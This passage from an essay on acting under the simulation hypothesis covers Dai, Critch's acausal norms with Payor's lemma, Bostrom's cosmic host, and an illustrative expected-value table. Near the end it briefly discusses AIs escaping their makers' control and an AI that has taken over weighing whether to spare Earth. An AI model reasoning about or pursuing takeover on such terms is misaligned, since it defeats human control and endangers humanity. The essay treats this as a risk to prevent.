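- The creators let us out because they think it is right.
- The creators let us out for reasons of their own, such as wanting someone to talk to.

Dai thinks we might also influence universes that don't simulate us. A superintelligence elsewhere might work out what we will decide without running us step by step, and act on the answer. Some universes might contain a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any computer program will ever stop. If one of its answers depended on what we decide, our decision would affect what happens there.

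Dai doesn't propose that anyone try this now. A superintelligence descended from us would first have to decide whether the attempt was wise. It could then use part of our universe's resources to search for richer universes and work out how to influence them. An error anywhere in this reasoning could waste an enormous amount of value, and no experiment would reveal it. Dai therefore wants our civilisation to become better at philosophy, and wants AI systems that can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of just deferring to them.

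Dai's argument might be a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises a reward so huge that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying. Dai isn't sure whether it is, but replies that he is only asking us to get into a position where we can find out what to do. This is a good defence of improving our philosophy, which would be useful even if nobody had simulated us, but it doesn't show that trying to leave the simulation would ever be worthwhile. Trying to exploit a flaw in the simulation would also be dangerous, since creators who noticed might end it. One reviewer of the essay agreed that nobody with a present-day human brain should take actions aimed mainly at other universes.

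### Following norms instead of seeking a bargain

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, rejects the usual story about how distant civilisations could trade, in which each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until they reach an agreement. He argues that they could reason about each other with far less computing power. One of his examples is Payor's lemma, a theorem about proofs. Let x mean that both civilisations cooperate, and let □x mean that there is a proof of x. Suppose they will cooperate if they can prove that a proof of cooperation would lead them to cooperate. It follows in six steps that they will cooperate:

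1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because anyone who can prove x can also prove what follows from it in step 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the assumption about how they behave.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because steps 1 to 4 are a proof of step 4.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

Neither civilisation has to simulate the other. Critch also thinks separate bargains are inefficient, and that civilisations would do better to work out what most others value and follow norms that nearly all of them could accept. He believes human moral philosophy has long been doing something like this. He expects the most widely shared norms to include respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or the border of a country, which others should cross only with consent. Under such a norm, aliens should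 get our consent before they visit the Earth.

For someone who may be simulated, this means doing what most people already think is right. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch develops the idea as a coordination game. The players try to give the same answer to a moral question by working out what a very diverse population of intelligent beings would agree on, using only knowledge that successful civilisations would share.

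Bostrom makes a related argument in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there are probably extremely powerful beings whose preferences we should consider. Our creators, if we have any, could be among them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) breaks this argument into six steps, including that such beings have preferences about places they don't control, and that a superintelligence could discover those preferences. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent.

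One reviewer of Critch's essay thought that norms among distant civilisations might differ greatly from ours. For example, most of them might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons unknown to us. Powerful civilisations might also see little need to be nice to weak ones, or might have already condemned us for how we treat animals. A commenter suspected that many of the participants would be AIs that had escaped their makers' control, and asked why civilisations wouldn't merge all their goals into one. Critch replied that merging is risky because a civilisation could exaggerate its preferences to get more than its share, so civilisations would need norms about boundaries first.

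Another commenter pointed out that some simulations might be worth running anyway, because believing that they may be simulated can influence followers of CDT. Indirect trade uses simulations for this purpose, so Critch's argument applies mainly to agents that respond to predictions alone. Critch doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey his norms, and says the norms don't solve the problem of AI safety.

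### Comparing the advice

All of these recommendations depend on what an action would achieve in three situations. Let u be the probability of being unsimulated, n the probability of having creators who don't react to the action, and r the probability of having creators who do. If the value of the action in these situations is U, Q and R, then

expected value = uU + nQ + rR

R is itself an average, because some creators may reward the action and others may punish it. As an illustration, suppose that u is 50 per cent, n is 49 per cent and r is 1 per cent, and let one unit be the good that a person does in a year of helping people nearby. The values in the table are made up to show how the comparison works:

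| Action | U | Q | R | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the long-term future | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Help people nearby | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow widely shared norms | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Live more dramatically | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Test whether we are simulated | 1 | 1 | −2,000 | −19 |
| Improve philosophy to reach a richer world | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,050 |

R assumes that if people live dramatically, 30 per cent of the creators who react will give a reward worth 100, and 20 per cent will impose an equal penalty. Following norms has the same chances of reward and penalty, and also does one unit of ordinary good. R assumes that one in five of the creators who react to the test would end a world worth 10,000. The test would be worth doing if fewer than about one in a hundred would do so.

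The last row depends almost entirely on R. It assumes that better philosophy adds one in a thousand to the chance that creators who react will let us into a world worth a billion. Improving philosophy beats long-term work only if this increase is above about one in 22,000. Nobody knows our creators' wishes well enough to estimate such a small effect, or even to be sure that it is positive. If better philosophy instead lowered the chance by one in a thousand, the expected value would be −9,950.

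If we set that row aside, long-term work is the best choice because of what it achieves if we are unsimulated. Matolcsi's advice fits this result. Although he wants survivors to devote resources to simulations, he thinks people today should keep trying to prevent an AI takeover in the normal way. Even if his scheme works, people who lose control of AI will keep little besides the Earth.

The same formula gives a different answer for an AI that has just taken over. In Matolcsi's example, such an AI has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation that rewards sparing the planet, so u is 1/3, n is 0 and r is 2/3. On the usual terms of ten planets for one, sparing the planet is worth

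1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 10 = 6.3 planets

on average. Here the creators' response decides the matter.
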